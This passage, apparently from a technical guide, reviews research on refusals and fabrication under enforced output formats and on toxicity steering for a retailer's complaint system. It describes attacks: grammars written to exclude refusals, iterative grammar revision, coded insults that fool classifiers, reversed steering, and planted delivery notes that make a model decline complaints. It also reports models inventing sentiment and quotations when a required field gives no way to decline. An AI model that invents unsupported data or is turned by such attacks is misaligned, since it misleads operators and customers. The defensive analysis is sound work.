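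That test doesn't show whether the models lack a safe choice or the harmful answers give them material to elaborate on. Adding a refusal option helps to separate these explanations, because the harmful answers remain. When the researchers added "I refuse to answer" as a fifth choice in English, GPT-4o's broader rate fell from 34.3% to 1.3%, Qwen3-Max's from 66.0% to 1.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 96.7% to 6.7%. The missing choice seems to have been most of the problem for these models. Llama-3.1-8B picked the refusal option in only 2.0% of cases and its rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%, so the missing choice was not its main problem.

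On GPT-4o, a safety instruction in the system prompt lowered the rate to 1.3%, the same as the refusal option did, but the researchers did not test the instruction on any other model. In the study's threat model, the attacker writes the question and the answers, and would be unlikely to add a refusal option. An operator can guarantee that option only by writing the list of answers, but controls the system prompt no matter who writes them.

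GPT-5 did best on the human-written questions, with a broader rate of at most 1.7% in Chinese and 4.3% in English. It did much worse on three sets of 300 Chinese questions written by language models, where its rate reached 12.0% on the set from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 49.3% on the set from Qwen3-Max, and 82.7% on the set it had generated itself. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 5.7% on the human-written Chinese questions to 99.7% on those from GPT-5. These figures are hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues did not apply the stricter scale to the generated questions, which they acknowledge may lie closer to the border of what is harmful. Still, a good result on a few hundred human-written questions is weak evidence of how a model will do on other questions.

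The researchers also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 210 harmful "choose and explain" questions paired with refusals, and on 210 harmless questions in the same format. On 60 new harmful questions, the broader rate fell from 65.0% to 0.0%. The model refused none of 60 new harmless questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 86.7% to 93.3%. In an earlier attempt without the harmless questions, the model learned to refuse harmless multiple-choice questions too, presumably because it was reacting to the format. The pilot covers one small model and one format, and zero failures in 60 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%.

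### Questions that the input cannot answer

For a complaint system, missing evidence is a more common reason to decline than a dangerous request. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how models respond when evidence is missing. One set of inputs was 40 social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text. Thirteen models were asked what people were saying about each post, so any specific answer had to be invented. They answered in prose, in JSON where each field also accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, and in JSON where no field accepted either. Code scored the JSON answers, and a language model scored the prose. The table shows the percentage of trials with an invented answer.

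| Model | Prose | JSON with a way to decline | JSON, real values required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100 | 92–100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case. When it answered in prose, it nearly always pointed out that there were no replies to read, but when the format had required fields, it invented the public mood all 40 times. The samples are small, but the 95% confidence intervals for the rate of invention are far apart (0% to 13% for prose, 91% to 100% for required fields).

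Usman presents this as a general result, in which the form itself causes models to invent answers. The table supports that for GPT-5.5 and less well for the rest. Most of the open models already invented an answer nearly every time in prose, so the format could hardly make them worse. They seem not to notice the missing evidence, or not to act on it, in any format. Usman also writes that all nine open models ignored the option to decline, which is nearly true of eight, but Gemma 4 26B avoided inventing an answer in 40% of trials when it had that option and in 12% when it answered in prose.

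The two low figures in the last column come mostly from models that broke the format. Haiku wrote a prose explanation instead of the record in all 40 trials, and Opus did so in 39 of 53. They could do this because the prompt requested the schema without enforcing it.

In a separate test, Usman enforced the schema on five open models and made "insufficient evidence" a legal value. All five still invented answers in every trial. Across 200 trials, they never declined in the fields for sentiment, themes or a typical reaction. They used the option 12 times in the field for how controversial the post was, after describing reactions that nobody had written. Usman reads this as a choice to decline only where declining has no consequences. The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that small models fill fields one at a time and "insufficient evidence" happens to be more probable after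 "controversy". Under either explanation, allowing a refusal was not enough to stop these models from inventing answers. The test didn't include any model that reliably declines in prose, so it doesn't show what Haiku or Opus would do with the schema enforced.

A second set of inputs, close to the retailer's own case, consisted of 20 support tickets that gave details such as priority and number of earlier contacts but noted that the customer's call had not been transcribed. The schema required the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a representative quotation. GPT-5.5 invented the sentiment in all 20 trials, typically inferring "frustrated" from a high priority and three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in 3 trials and a quotation in none, because it could write "no quote available" into a text field. The sentiment field accepted only a fixed list of labels, so it had no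 room for such a remark. The retailer's schema has one field of each kind, and the evidence suggests that the sentiment label is the one more likely to be invented.

None of the three Claude models invented anything about the tickets, including Sonnet, which had described imaginary crowds in 90% of trials. Usman suggests that safety training teaches models to treat inventing one person's words as harmful, but generalising about a crowd as mere summary. However, the ticket schema also asked for a verbatim quotation, which made the problem more obvious. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every field correctly, so they had not refused out of general caution.

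Usman, an independent author working alone, tested English text in two invented domains, with 10 to 53 trials per condition, and reached the commercial models through command-line tools that may add their own instructions. The exact percentages will not apply to other systems. However, the difference between GPT-5.5's results with prose and with required fields is too large to dismiss for these reasons, and an operator can repeat the experiment in an afternoon.

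### Training a harmless answer in the required format

If a grammar excludes every refusal, a model can stay safe only by producing something harmless that the grammar permits. Zhang and colleagues found that requiring valid code raised the rate of harmful answers to malicious requests by more than 30 percentage points on average across ten models, because a prose refusal is not valid code.

Their defence, CodeShield, teaches the model an order of preference over three kinds of response to a malicious request:

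prose refusal ≻ harmless code ≻ harmful code

The model should refuse in prose when it can, and fall back on harmless code when the format rules out that top choice by allowing only code. In the numerical example above, learning this fallback means changing the ratio between 0.009 and 0.001, which training on prose refusals may not do.

CodeShield trains this order with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. For a preferred response y⁺ and a dispreferred response y⁻, it minimises

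−log σ( s(c, y⁺) − s(c, y⁻) ), where s(c, y) = β · log [ p(y | c) / p₀(y | c) ]

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy of the original, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when training raises the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻, compared with the original model.

The researchers extracted 744 malicious coding requests from an existing safety dataset and had a language model expand them to 2,000. Another model wrote a refusal to each request. The target model itself wrote the harmful code under a code grammar, so that training would lower the probability of code it would actually produce. For the harmless code, the researchers gave each request five unrelated snippets, drawn at random from a large public collection of programming exercises. Each snippet yielded two pairs, one ranking the refusal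 above the snippet and one ranking the snippet above the harmful code, for 20,000 pairs in total. The researchers also trained on 40,000 ordinary programming tasks to preserve the model's general ability.

For comparison, they also trained the same models on ordinary preference pairs, in which a prose refusal is preferred to harmful code. The table gives the percentage of malicious requests that led to harmful output, averaged over two benchmarks.

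| Model | Output | Original | Ordinary refusal training | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Free | 28.4 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Code only | 83.1 | 77.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Free | 71.9 | 34.3 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code only | 84.3 | 45.5 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Free | 54.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Code only | 66.7 | 46.6 | 7.9 |

After ordinary refusal training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B appeared safe when tested with free output but remained almost as dangerous as before when it could write only code. On the other two models, the training partly carried over to code-only output, probably because it also made harmful code less likely, but about half of the requests still succeeded.

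The effect on ordinary programming ability varied by model. The share of problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over two benchmarks, fell from 68.6% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and rose slightly for Qwen2.5-7B. It fell by nearly 7 points for Llama 3 8B, although ordinary refusal training reduced that model's score by more.

### Fixed replies and varied ones

CodeShield trains the model to answer malicious requests with random snippets of code. A single harmless reply, such as a comment that declines, would be simpler and easier to recognise, but whoever controls the grammar could exclude it. For example, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often answered malicious requests under a code grammar with the same do-nothing statement. When Zhang and colleagues used a grammar without that statement, GPT-5's rate of harmful output on one benchmark rose from 55.5% to 70.3%. Random snippets have no common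 feature to exclude, and a grammar that ruled out most of their structures would also rule out much of what a malicious program needs.

The researchers checked this by having another language model revise the grammar for up to ten rounds, each time trying to exclude the harmless code it had just seen. The rate of harmful output rose in four of six comparisons and fell in two, and the highest rate was 12.6%. They call the increase small, but they counted only the response from the last round. A persistent attacker would keep the best response from any round, so the true rate against such an attacker is probably higher.

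Fixed refusal wording has a different drawback in prose. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal in a safety dataset into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reason that follows. They fine-tuned four base models, each on 256 safety examples mixed with 1,024 ordinary ones, and varied only the form of the refusals. They tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound dangerous.

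Llama-3.1-8B properly answered 39% of the harmless requests in one benchmark after training on statements with reasons, and 71% after training on reasons alone. Rewriting the reasons to name the requested action raised this to 80%. Safety stayed about the same on one set of harmful requests, but on another the model's compliance rose from 2% to 6% after training on reasons alone. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

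Kim and Kim attribute the false refusals, in which the model declines harmless requests, to repetition. The stock statement follows alarming words so often in the training data that the words alone come to trigger it. When they replaced it with 15 different wordings, the model answered 55% of the harmless requests, better than 39% but well short of 71%. Even a friendly opening with no hint of refusal, placed before every reason, lowered the figure to 44%.

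The two studies favour variety for different reasons, and neither tests what the other does. Kim and Kim did not enforce any format, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often CodeShield returns irrelevant code when an innocent request sounds malicious. This matters because a user cannot tell from a random snippet that the model has declined. A programmer would soon notice, but in a database a harmless, unrelated record is an error, so the retailer cannot use this defence as it stands. However, the retailer controls its own grammar and nobody else can exclude a fixed reply from it, so the retailer can make refusal a permanent option in the schema.

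### Breaking the format or refusing inside it

When Haiku answers in prose instead of JSON, the database receives no invented data. In that respect, breaking the format is much better than following it. But the next program gets only a parsing error, which looks the same as one caused by a crash or a cut-off record. Operators usually respond to parsing errors by retrying.

Retrying can undo the refusal. In Usman's test with required fields, Opus refused in prose in 39 of 53 trials and invented an answer in 7 of the other 14. A program that repeats the request until it gets a readable record discards the refusals, so if those trials are typical, at least half of the records it stores are inventions, compared with 13% of single attempts. Switching to another model after a failure can be worse. A system that falls back from Haiku to Sonnet would replace a model that declined every time with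 one that invented an answer in 90% of trials.

A refusal inside the format avoids these problems because the record passes validation and a program can interpret it. Opus improvised something similar for the untranscribed tickets, returning valid JSON with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason, though not in the requested schema. Usman calls this a structured refusal and recommends that developers train models to produce one. In the comparison on social media posts, only GPT-5.5 with an option to decline produced neither invented content nor broken records.

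A refusal option only helps if the model uses it, and the small open models in both studies mostly didn't. An operator who relies on such a model needs another safeguard, such as code that checks whether the complaint contains any text before the model sees it. Attackers could also exploit the option. For example, a courier could add a delivery note that leads the model to decline every complaint about that courier. Declined records should therefore go to a person rather than into an archive.

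### How commercial interfaces report a refusal

When OpenAI launched its enforced formats, it gave the model a way to refuse instead of filling in the schema. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a separate refusal value in the response, which lets a program detect that the model has declined. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, keeps this arrangement. The refusal arrives in its own field or as an item marked as a refusal, depending on which of the company's interfaces the program uses.

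Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also lets a refusal override the schema. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the response then gives "refusal" as the reason generation stopped, and its text may not match the schema. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that such a response arrives with a success code, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. Refused requests in batch jobs also appear among the successful ones. According to the guide, this signal comes from classifiers that check the output for policy violations, while refusals that the model writes itself arrive as standard text. A program should be ready for both kinds of refusal.

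With these interfaces, the company lets the model refuse outside the schema, so the zero probability described at the start of this section doesn't apply to every refusal. When an operator runs an open model under a plain mask, the model can refuse only if the grammar allows it.

The signals cover refusals for safety reasons, so they wouldn't apply to a complaint with no text. OpenAI says the model will always try to follow the schema and may therefore make up values when the input is unrelated to the schema. The company recommends telling the model in the prompt to return empty values in such cases. Usman's results suggest this isn't enough unless the schema also permits empty values. When Usman added an instruction not to infer sentiment but left the required fields unchanged, GPT-5.5 and three of the other five models tested kept inventing answers as before, though with only ten trials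 each.

Technical limits can lead schema designers to remove a model's option to give no answer. OpenAI requires every field to be present, so an optional value needs a field that also accepts null, the JSON symbol for "nothing here". Anthropic allows at most 16 such fields per request because they make the grammar harder to compile, and it advises developers to make fields required where possible. This advice helps with compilation, but it risks forcing the model to give an answer it can't support. Adding a value such as "unclear" to a list of labels avoids both problems, since the field stays required and has only one type.

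### A new schema for the complaint record

The retailer's schema needs separate ways to indicate that the sentiment is unclear and that no record is possible. A sarcastic complaint can have a clear summary even when its tone is unclear, but an empty message has no content to summarize or tone to classify.

The new schema therefore allows two kinds of record:

```
{"result": {"outcome": "recorded",
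            "sentiment": "unclear",
            "summary": "The customer describes the delivery as 'impressive'."}}

{"result": {"outcome": "not_recorded",
            "reason": "no_readable_text"}}
```

The sentiment label now accepts "unclear" as a fourth value. The reason for a refusal comes from a short fixed list that also includes "unsupported_language", "unsafe_request" and "other". A free-text reason would be more informative, but it would give an attacker another place to put text that staff will read. The outer "result" field is needed because OpenAI's interface does not accept a choice between two kinds of record at the top level of a schema.

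The model writes the outcome first, and the grammar then allows only the fields that fit it. After "not_recorded" there is no sentiment field, so the model cannot decline in one field and invent an answer in the next, as Usman's open models did. The disadvantage is that the model must choose the outcome before it writes anything else, although a model that reasons in a hidden scratchpad can examine the complaint first. Usman's schemas offered the option to decline in each field rather than once for the whole record, so the retailer has to test whether its own model uses the new option any better.

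The retailer should remove the ethnicity field from the earlier example because it has no use for a guess. If a law required it to record the ethnicity customers report, the field would need a "not stated" value. Some tests of social bias also lack this option.

The firm that processes complaints for many shops should add the outer structure itself rather than rely on each shop to include it. It can also reject any required field whose fixed list of values includes no way to decline. Usman proposes an automatic check of this kind and reports that it would have flagged every case in which a model invented answers every time.

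The program that receives the response then has to tell the possible results apart:

1. If the response carries the provider's refusal signal, send the complaint to a person. Do not retry it.
2. If the response reached the token limit, treat it as an error.
3. Otherwise, check it against the schema and count the words of the summary. Anthropic's interface does not enforce string lengths, and it may change the capitalisation of a label, so the comparison should ignore case.
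4. If the text is not a valid record, keep it and look for a prose refusal before deciding whether to retry.
5. If the outcome is "not_recorded", send the complaint to a person along with the reason.

At no point should the program replace a missing label with "neutral", which would bring the invented opinion back in ordinary code.

Before switching over, the retailer can copy the design of Usman's ticket test by running the same complaints through the model twice, first with the text removed and the other details left in, then with the text restored. The share of complaints in the first run that receive a sentiment other than "unclear" shows how often the model still invents an answer. The share marked "not_recorded" in the second run shows how many real complaints the new option would lose.

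## Steering text away from toxic content

The retailer bans insults in the summary, a field where the grammar permits any wording. The grammar can't realistically enforce this ban, because nobody could list every harmless summary, even though the 40-word limit makes their number finite. The same word can be insulting or harmless depending on context, as in "the courier was a snake" and "the parcel contained a toy snake." Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* that toxic text ranges from profanity to threats and attacks on identity, and that people from different social and cultural backgrounds disagree about what is offensive.

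A mask can still block individual words, but it may make the writing more awkward. Ko and colleagues added a mask to their own steering method, setting the probability of 403 listed words to zero in Llama-2-7B. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the highest toxicity score per prompt fell on average from 0.43 to 0.18, but perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7. A perplexity of 10 means that a larger model reading the text was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. High values usually indicate awkward writing.

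Most systems estimate toxicity with a classifier, a model that returns the probability that a text is toxic. Researchers have mostly used Perspective, a Google service, and count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) cites a 2020 figure that Perspective agrees with human raters 88% of the time at that threshold. Steering uses such estimates to change the text while the language model is writing it.

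### One guided step

Let a be the event that the finished text is harmless. Software should then pick the next token v with the probability it would have if the model produced only harmless texts. Bayes' rule gives

p(v | s, c, a) = p(v | s, c) · p(a | sv, c) / p(a | s, c)

This is the exact rule given for valid outputs in the discussion of formats, with "harmless" in place of "valid"; sv is again the output so far with v added. However, a classifier can only estimate whether a finished summary is harmless, whereas a parser can determine whether a finished record is valid. The denominator is the same for every v, so the software multiplies the first two factors and rescales the products.

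An ordinary classifier would have to run once for every candidate token, so many methods score only the most probable ones. GeDi (2020) avoids the problem with a small language model that can imitate either harmless or toxic text. Write ā for "toxic". From the probabilities that the small model gives to the text under each label, Bayes' rule yields an estimate for all candidates at once:

p(a | sv) = p(a) · p(sv | a) / [ p(a) · p(sv | a) + p(ā) · p(sv | ā) ]

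DExperts (2021) uses two small language models, an "expert" trained on harmless text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text. A language model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, DExperts samples from

q = softmax( z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻) )

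which amounts to multiplying each p(v) by [ p⁺(v) / p⁻(v) ]^α and rescaling. A token loses probability if the anti-expert favours it more than the expert does, and α sets the strength.

Suppose the summary so far reads "The courier was" and the model knows only three tokens.

| | "late" | "rude" | "stupid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Classifier's estimate of "harmless" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
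| **After classifier guidance** | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Expert | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Anti-expert | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **After DExperts with α = 1** | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

For classifier guidance, the products are 0.285, 0.160 and 0.050, and dividing them by their sum of 0.495 gives the third row. Squaring the classifier's estimates would cut the probability of "stupid" to about 1%, and doubling α would cut it to 0.5%, but neither would make the word impossible.

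If an abusive complaint leads the model to give "stupid" a probability of 0.98, "late" 0.012 and "rude" 0.008, guidance with the same classifier estimates still leaves "stupid" at 0.85. Steering multiplies the token's probability by a small positive number, rather than by zero as a mask would, so an attacker can cancel the reduction by raising the model's own probability far enough.

### Harmless and toxic prompts

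RealToxicityPrompts (2020) has long been the standard test. It contains 100,000 passages of English web text, each cut in half. The first half serves as a prompt, which a model continues by up to 20 tokens, usually 25 times. Researchers report the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Ko and colleagues point out that earlier work mostly used harmless prompts and GPT-2.

Zhuang and Sun (2025), in *PG-CE*, compared the older methods on GPT-2 Large with 7,785 harmless and 2,122 toxic prompts. Ko and colleagues tested newer models with their own method, SASA, which uses about two million human-rated comments to fit a boundary between toxic and harmless text in the model's internal representations. During generation, SASA computes how far each candidate token would place the text from that boundary and raises the logits of tokens that would put it on the harmless side. Ko and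 colleagues took their toxic prompts from the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts, which had reliably led several early models to produce toxic text. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a toxic continuation, before and after steering.

| Study and model | Method | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Sun, GPT-2 Large | DExperts | 38.2 → 10.0 | 84.2 → 42.2 |
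| Zhuang and Sun, GPT-2 Large | GeDi | 38.2 → 24.8 | 84.2 → 34.2 |
| Ko and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | SASA | 19.0 → 2.1 | 97.4 → 44.7 |
| Ko and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SASA | – | 89.2 → 17.1 |

DExperts eliminated about three quarters of the failures on harmless prompts but only half of those on toxic prompts, and perplexity nearly tripled on both. SASA shows a similar gap on Llama-2-7B with a smaller loss of fluency. GeDi instead removed a larger share of the failures on toxic prompts (59%) than on harmless ones (35%), but a third of the toxic prompts still produced toxic text, and GeDi's output was the least fluent of all.

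The gap arises partly because abusive input makes abusive continuations more probable, as in the example with 0.98. A classifier that reads both the prompt and the output may also become less useful, because guidance depends only on the ratios between its estimates. If abuse in the prompt lowers the three estimates in the worked step to 0.10, 0.09 and 0.05, guidance leaves "stupid" at 34% instead of 10%. The retailer can avoid this second problem by showing the classifier only the summary, not the complaint.

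The rates are hard to compare between studies. Zhuang and Sun report 38.2% for unsteered GPT-2 Large on harmless prompts, while Ko and colleagues report 19.1%. Part of the difference may come from the scorer. Zhuang and Sun used a model trained to imitate Perspective, and Perspective has changed over the years.

Temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, makes a large difference too. Saglam and Kalogerias reran the older methods on the challenging prompts at a temperature of 0.1, with three continuations per prompt. DExperts lowered GPT-2 Large's rate from 63.9% to 56.2%, and SASA lowered it to 59.6% at its most effective strength. At this temperature the model nearly always picks the most probable token, so steering has little effect unless it changes which token that is. Operators who want consistent records often choose low temperatures, so results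 obtained at 1.0 may not apply to them.

Results on newer models are mixed. Saglam and Kalogerias tested SASA on Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, at a temperature of 1.0, and it reduced the rate only from 63.7% to 59.5%. However, they ran it at a lower strength than Ko and colleagues used for their best results.

### Steering with complete drafts

Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-Regressive Biasing*, revise a whole response repeatedly instead of judging it only as it grows. Their algorithm works as follows:

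1. The language model writes a complete response.
2. The classifier's gradient shows which replacement tokens would make the response less toxic. The algorithm draws one token for each position from the 250 that the language model finds most probable there. These "bias tokens" need not form a fluent sentence.
3. The language model writes the response again from left to right, with a penalty on tokens that differ in meaning from the bias token at the same position.
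4. The algorithm repeats the second and third steps and returns the draft that the classifier rates best.

In the third step, the model picks the token v that maximises

zᵢ(v) − wᵢ · rᵢ · ‖ e(bᵢ) − e(v) ‖²

where bᵢ is the bias token at position i and e(v) is the embedding of v, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. The factor rᵢ scales the penalty to the size of the logits, and wᵢ sets its strength.

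Pynadath and Zhang tested this on GPT-2 Large with 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 20 rounds of revision. The worst Perspective toxicity score per prompt averaged 0.211, compared with 0.264 for BOLT, an earlier method that also uses gradients, but 6.8% of outputs were toxic with both methods. The new method processed 23 tokens per second and BOLT 9.5, but these figures count the tokens of every draft. With 20 rounds, the new method produces about one finished token per second.

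Saglam and Kalogerias leave the next-token probabilities alone and change the prompt's embeddings instead. Let X be the embeddings and Φ(X) the toxicity score of the text that the model generates from them. Their method, TIDE, generates and scores a continuation, then does the same for 8 or 16 slightly altered copies of the prompt. It estimates the direction in which toxicity rises as

g = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X) ] / μ · Uᵢ

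where N is the number of copies, Uᵢ is the random noise added to copy i, and μ is the size of the change. TIDE then moves X a fixed distance in the opposite direction, stays within a set limit around the original prompt, and repeats until the score drops below 0.5 or ten rounds have passed. The changes are so small that the embeddings still decode to the same words. The method needs no training and no access to the model's weights, but the operator must be able to feed embeddings directly into the model.

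The next table gives results on the challenging prompts at a temperature of 0.1. Each cell shows the percentage of prompts with a toxic continuation, followed by perplexity in brackets. RAD is a 2023 method in which a separately trained model scores the candidate tokens.

| Model | Unsteered | RAD, medium strength | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 63.9 (4.1) | 6.6 (6.3) | 0.3 (5.5) |
| Gemma 2-2B | 58.8 (3.4) | 8.5 (5.0) | 0.2 (4.6) |
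| Qwen3-4B | 29.5 (4.3) | 6.7 (5.3) | 0.3 (4.2) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 61.7 (3.5) | 9.8 (5.2) | 6.0 (5.2) |

On the harmless prompts of BOLD, another benchmark, none of the four models exceeded 1.4% even without steering, so only the toxic prompts are a useful test of the method.

The near-zero rates need a caveat because TIDE keeps searching until Perspective scores the text below 0.5, and the test counts outputs that Perspective scores above 0.5. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE and RAD have almost the same average worst score (0.156 and 0.159) but very different toxic rates, as one would expect from a method that stops just below the threshold. TIDE also took 3 to 9 seconds per prompt on average, compared with about 1 second for RAD.

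### Why steering can fail under attack

Steering favours any text that the classifier rates as harmless, including text that it rates wrongly. Suppose an attacker's complaint replaces "stupid" with a coded insult that the classifier doesn't recognise and scores 0.95 for harmlessness. In the worked step, guidance then raises the insult's probability from 50% to 52%, because the classifier gives "rude" a lower score. Stronger guidance raises it further. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives more general conditions under which optimising an imperfect score too hard must make true performance worse. Attackers can also search for a classifier's errors systematically, as the 2019 triggers against film-review classifiers showed.

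A second weakness is that the classifier judges unfinished text. Bayes' rule requires the probability that the finished text will be harmless, but a classifier trained on whole comments estimates whether the text so far is toxic. It may penalise the last word of "It would be wrong to call the courier stupid", although the sentence defends him. It may also accept each word of a sentence until an insult becomes clear near the end, when few harmless endings remain. Methods that score complete drafts avoid this problem, but scoring complete drafts is part of the reason they are slow.

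Scoring the results with the guiding classifier hides both kinds of error. Pynadath and Zhang checked for this in a test where the methods had to produce positive text. For BOLT, the guiding classifier gave an average probability of 90.3% that the text was positive, while another classifier, trained on the same reviews but with different embeddings, gave 74.7%. The two classifiers agreed almost exactly for a third method, MuCOLA, so the size of the error depends on the method.

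In the toxicity test, the classifier that guided generation rated BOLT's output about half as toxic as that of COLD, another older method (0.065 and 0.136). Perspective's average worst scores for the two were practically equal (0.264 and 0.266), although it labelled fewer of BOLT's outputs as toxic. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that the choice of evaluator also affects how much robustness researchers attribute to defences against harmful requests.

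Saglam and Kalogerias rescored their outputs with Detoxify, an open-source classifier that the search had not used. At similar fluency, TIDE still had lower average toxicity scores than RAD on all four models. Its advantage shrank from 25% to 6% on GPT-2 Large but remained substantial on Qwen3-4B. These results support the claim that TIDE reduces toxicity, but they don't confirm the near-zero failure rates, because the comparison covers only average scores.

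Even a second scorer may share the first one's blind spots. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, also published the comments used to train Pynadath and Zhang's guiding classifier. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counted 61 papers that had used Perspective to evaluate language models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, so an operator building a system now needs a different scorer.

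The toxic prompts in these experiments are passages from the web, not attempts to defeat the steering method, so a determined attacker would probably have more success than the tables show. Anyone who runs an open model controls the decoding software and could even reverse the method to steer towards toxic text, a risk that *Beyond Tokens* (2026) raises for related safety techniques. The retailer's customers don't have this access.

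### Using steering beside safety training

Steering can reduce toxicity even in models that have had safety training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had such training, produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 89.2% of the challenging prompts, and SASA reduced this to 17.1%. The task was to continue abusive text, whereas safety training mostly teaches models to refuse requests.

SASA also worked better on this model than on Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training. Ko and colleagues suggest that this is because an aligned model's internal representations carry more information about toxicity. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) offers some support, since it found that instruction-tuned models detect toxic sentences better than their base versions. But the two Llama models also come from different generations, so training may not be the only reason.

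Steering against toxicity can't replace training to refuse. A toxicity classifier would let through polite instructions for committing fraud because they contain no insults. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) treats reducing toxicity and refusing harmful requests as distinct goals, and reports that applying this kind of steering directly to harmful requests did not balance safety and usefulness well.

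Some defences against harmful requests still use the idea of an anti-expert. *TERM* (2026) describes one called ROSE, which runs the model with a prompt that reverses its safety instructions, then suppresses the outputs that this prompt makes more likely, so it needs no separately trained anti-expert. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also avoid external models in *DSCD*, because these take extra resources and make the text less fluent.

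For the retailer, steering makes sense if it runs an open model itself and its ordinary complaints contain a lot of swearing. It can combine steering with the format mask by multiplying the two factors:

q(v | s, c) ∝ p(v | s, c) · m(s, v) · p(a | sv, c)

The mask still guarantees the format. The retailer should switch steering off for the sentiment label, because favoring pleasant words could turn "negative" into "positive".

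The retailer has to choose the steering strength for its summaries by experiment. On Llama 3.1-8B, RAD at a moderate strength cut the rate of toxic continuations from 61.7% to 14.1% and raised perplexity from 3.5 to 4.5. At ten times that strength, the rate fell to 1.0% and perplexity reached 30. Strong steering could also remove the substance of a complaint, such as a customer's report that an assistant mocked her for being Roma, and it can suppress harmless text in some dialects more than in others. A person should therefore compare steered and unsteered summaries of the same complaints, including abusive ones, at the temperature the retailer will use. A different classifier from the one that guides generation should score the summaries, and it can later serve as a separate filter on finished ones.

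Ko, Pynadath, Saglam and their co-authors steered only open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A retailer that uses a large commercial model usually cannot apply these methods, because the methods need embeddings or next-token probabilities that the provider does not fully expose.

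## Constraints written as instructions

When steering is not available, the retailer can write its rules into the prompt, including the 40-word limit and new rules such as "discuss only the complaint". This takes a few sentences and no extra software, and it works even with rules that no grammar can express.

However, nothing enforces such a rule, because the software samples from p(v | s, c) without the factor m that a mask would add. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a violation normally remains possible. Its probability is

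Pr[ y breaks C | c ] = Σ p(y | c), summed over every output y that breaks C

When C is a format, Hu and Wu (*RL-Struct*, 2025) call this sum the "structure gap". Training can shrink it. Developers first fine-tune a model on instructions paired with good responses, then usually train it on comparisons between responses, which makes the preferred ones more probable. If code can test a rule, they can also have the model write several responses, score each with a program and reinforce those that pass. Hu and Wu trained Qwen3-4B this way to write recipes as JSON. Its output was valid JSON 92.1% of the time, compared with 72.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on examples.

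### The same rule in different words

The usual test of whether models follow written constraints is IFEval, a 2023 set of 541 prompts covering 25 kinds of formatting rule that code can check, such as a minimum number of words. Recent models score above 90%. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models still score as well when the prompts change slightly. In a pilot with Qwen3-8B, they took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Even a change from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model fail on many of the prompts.

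They then built IFEval++, which adds nine variants to every original prompt, three of each type:

- Rewording keeps the task and the constraint but changes the phrasing.
- A distractor adds another requirement, compatible with the first, that the scoring ignores.
- Reconfiguration changes the constraint slightly, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". If the constraint has no adjustable value, it changes the task instead.

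One language model wrote the variants, and a second, with the scoring code in its prompt, filtered out flawed ones. In a trial with 900 deliberately flawed prompts, the filter caught 898.

For a group of k related prompts with responses y₁, …, yₖ, the measure is

reliable@k = 1 if every one of y₁, …, yₖ passes, and 0 otherwise

The reported score is the average over all 541 groups. Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models, with each model always picking the most probable token, so differences within a group come from the prompts, not random sampling. The table shows the most reliable model of each type and the two largest drops.

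| Model | Original prompt passed (%) | All ten passed (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 78.4 | 18.3 |
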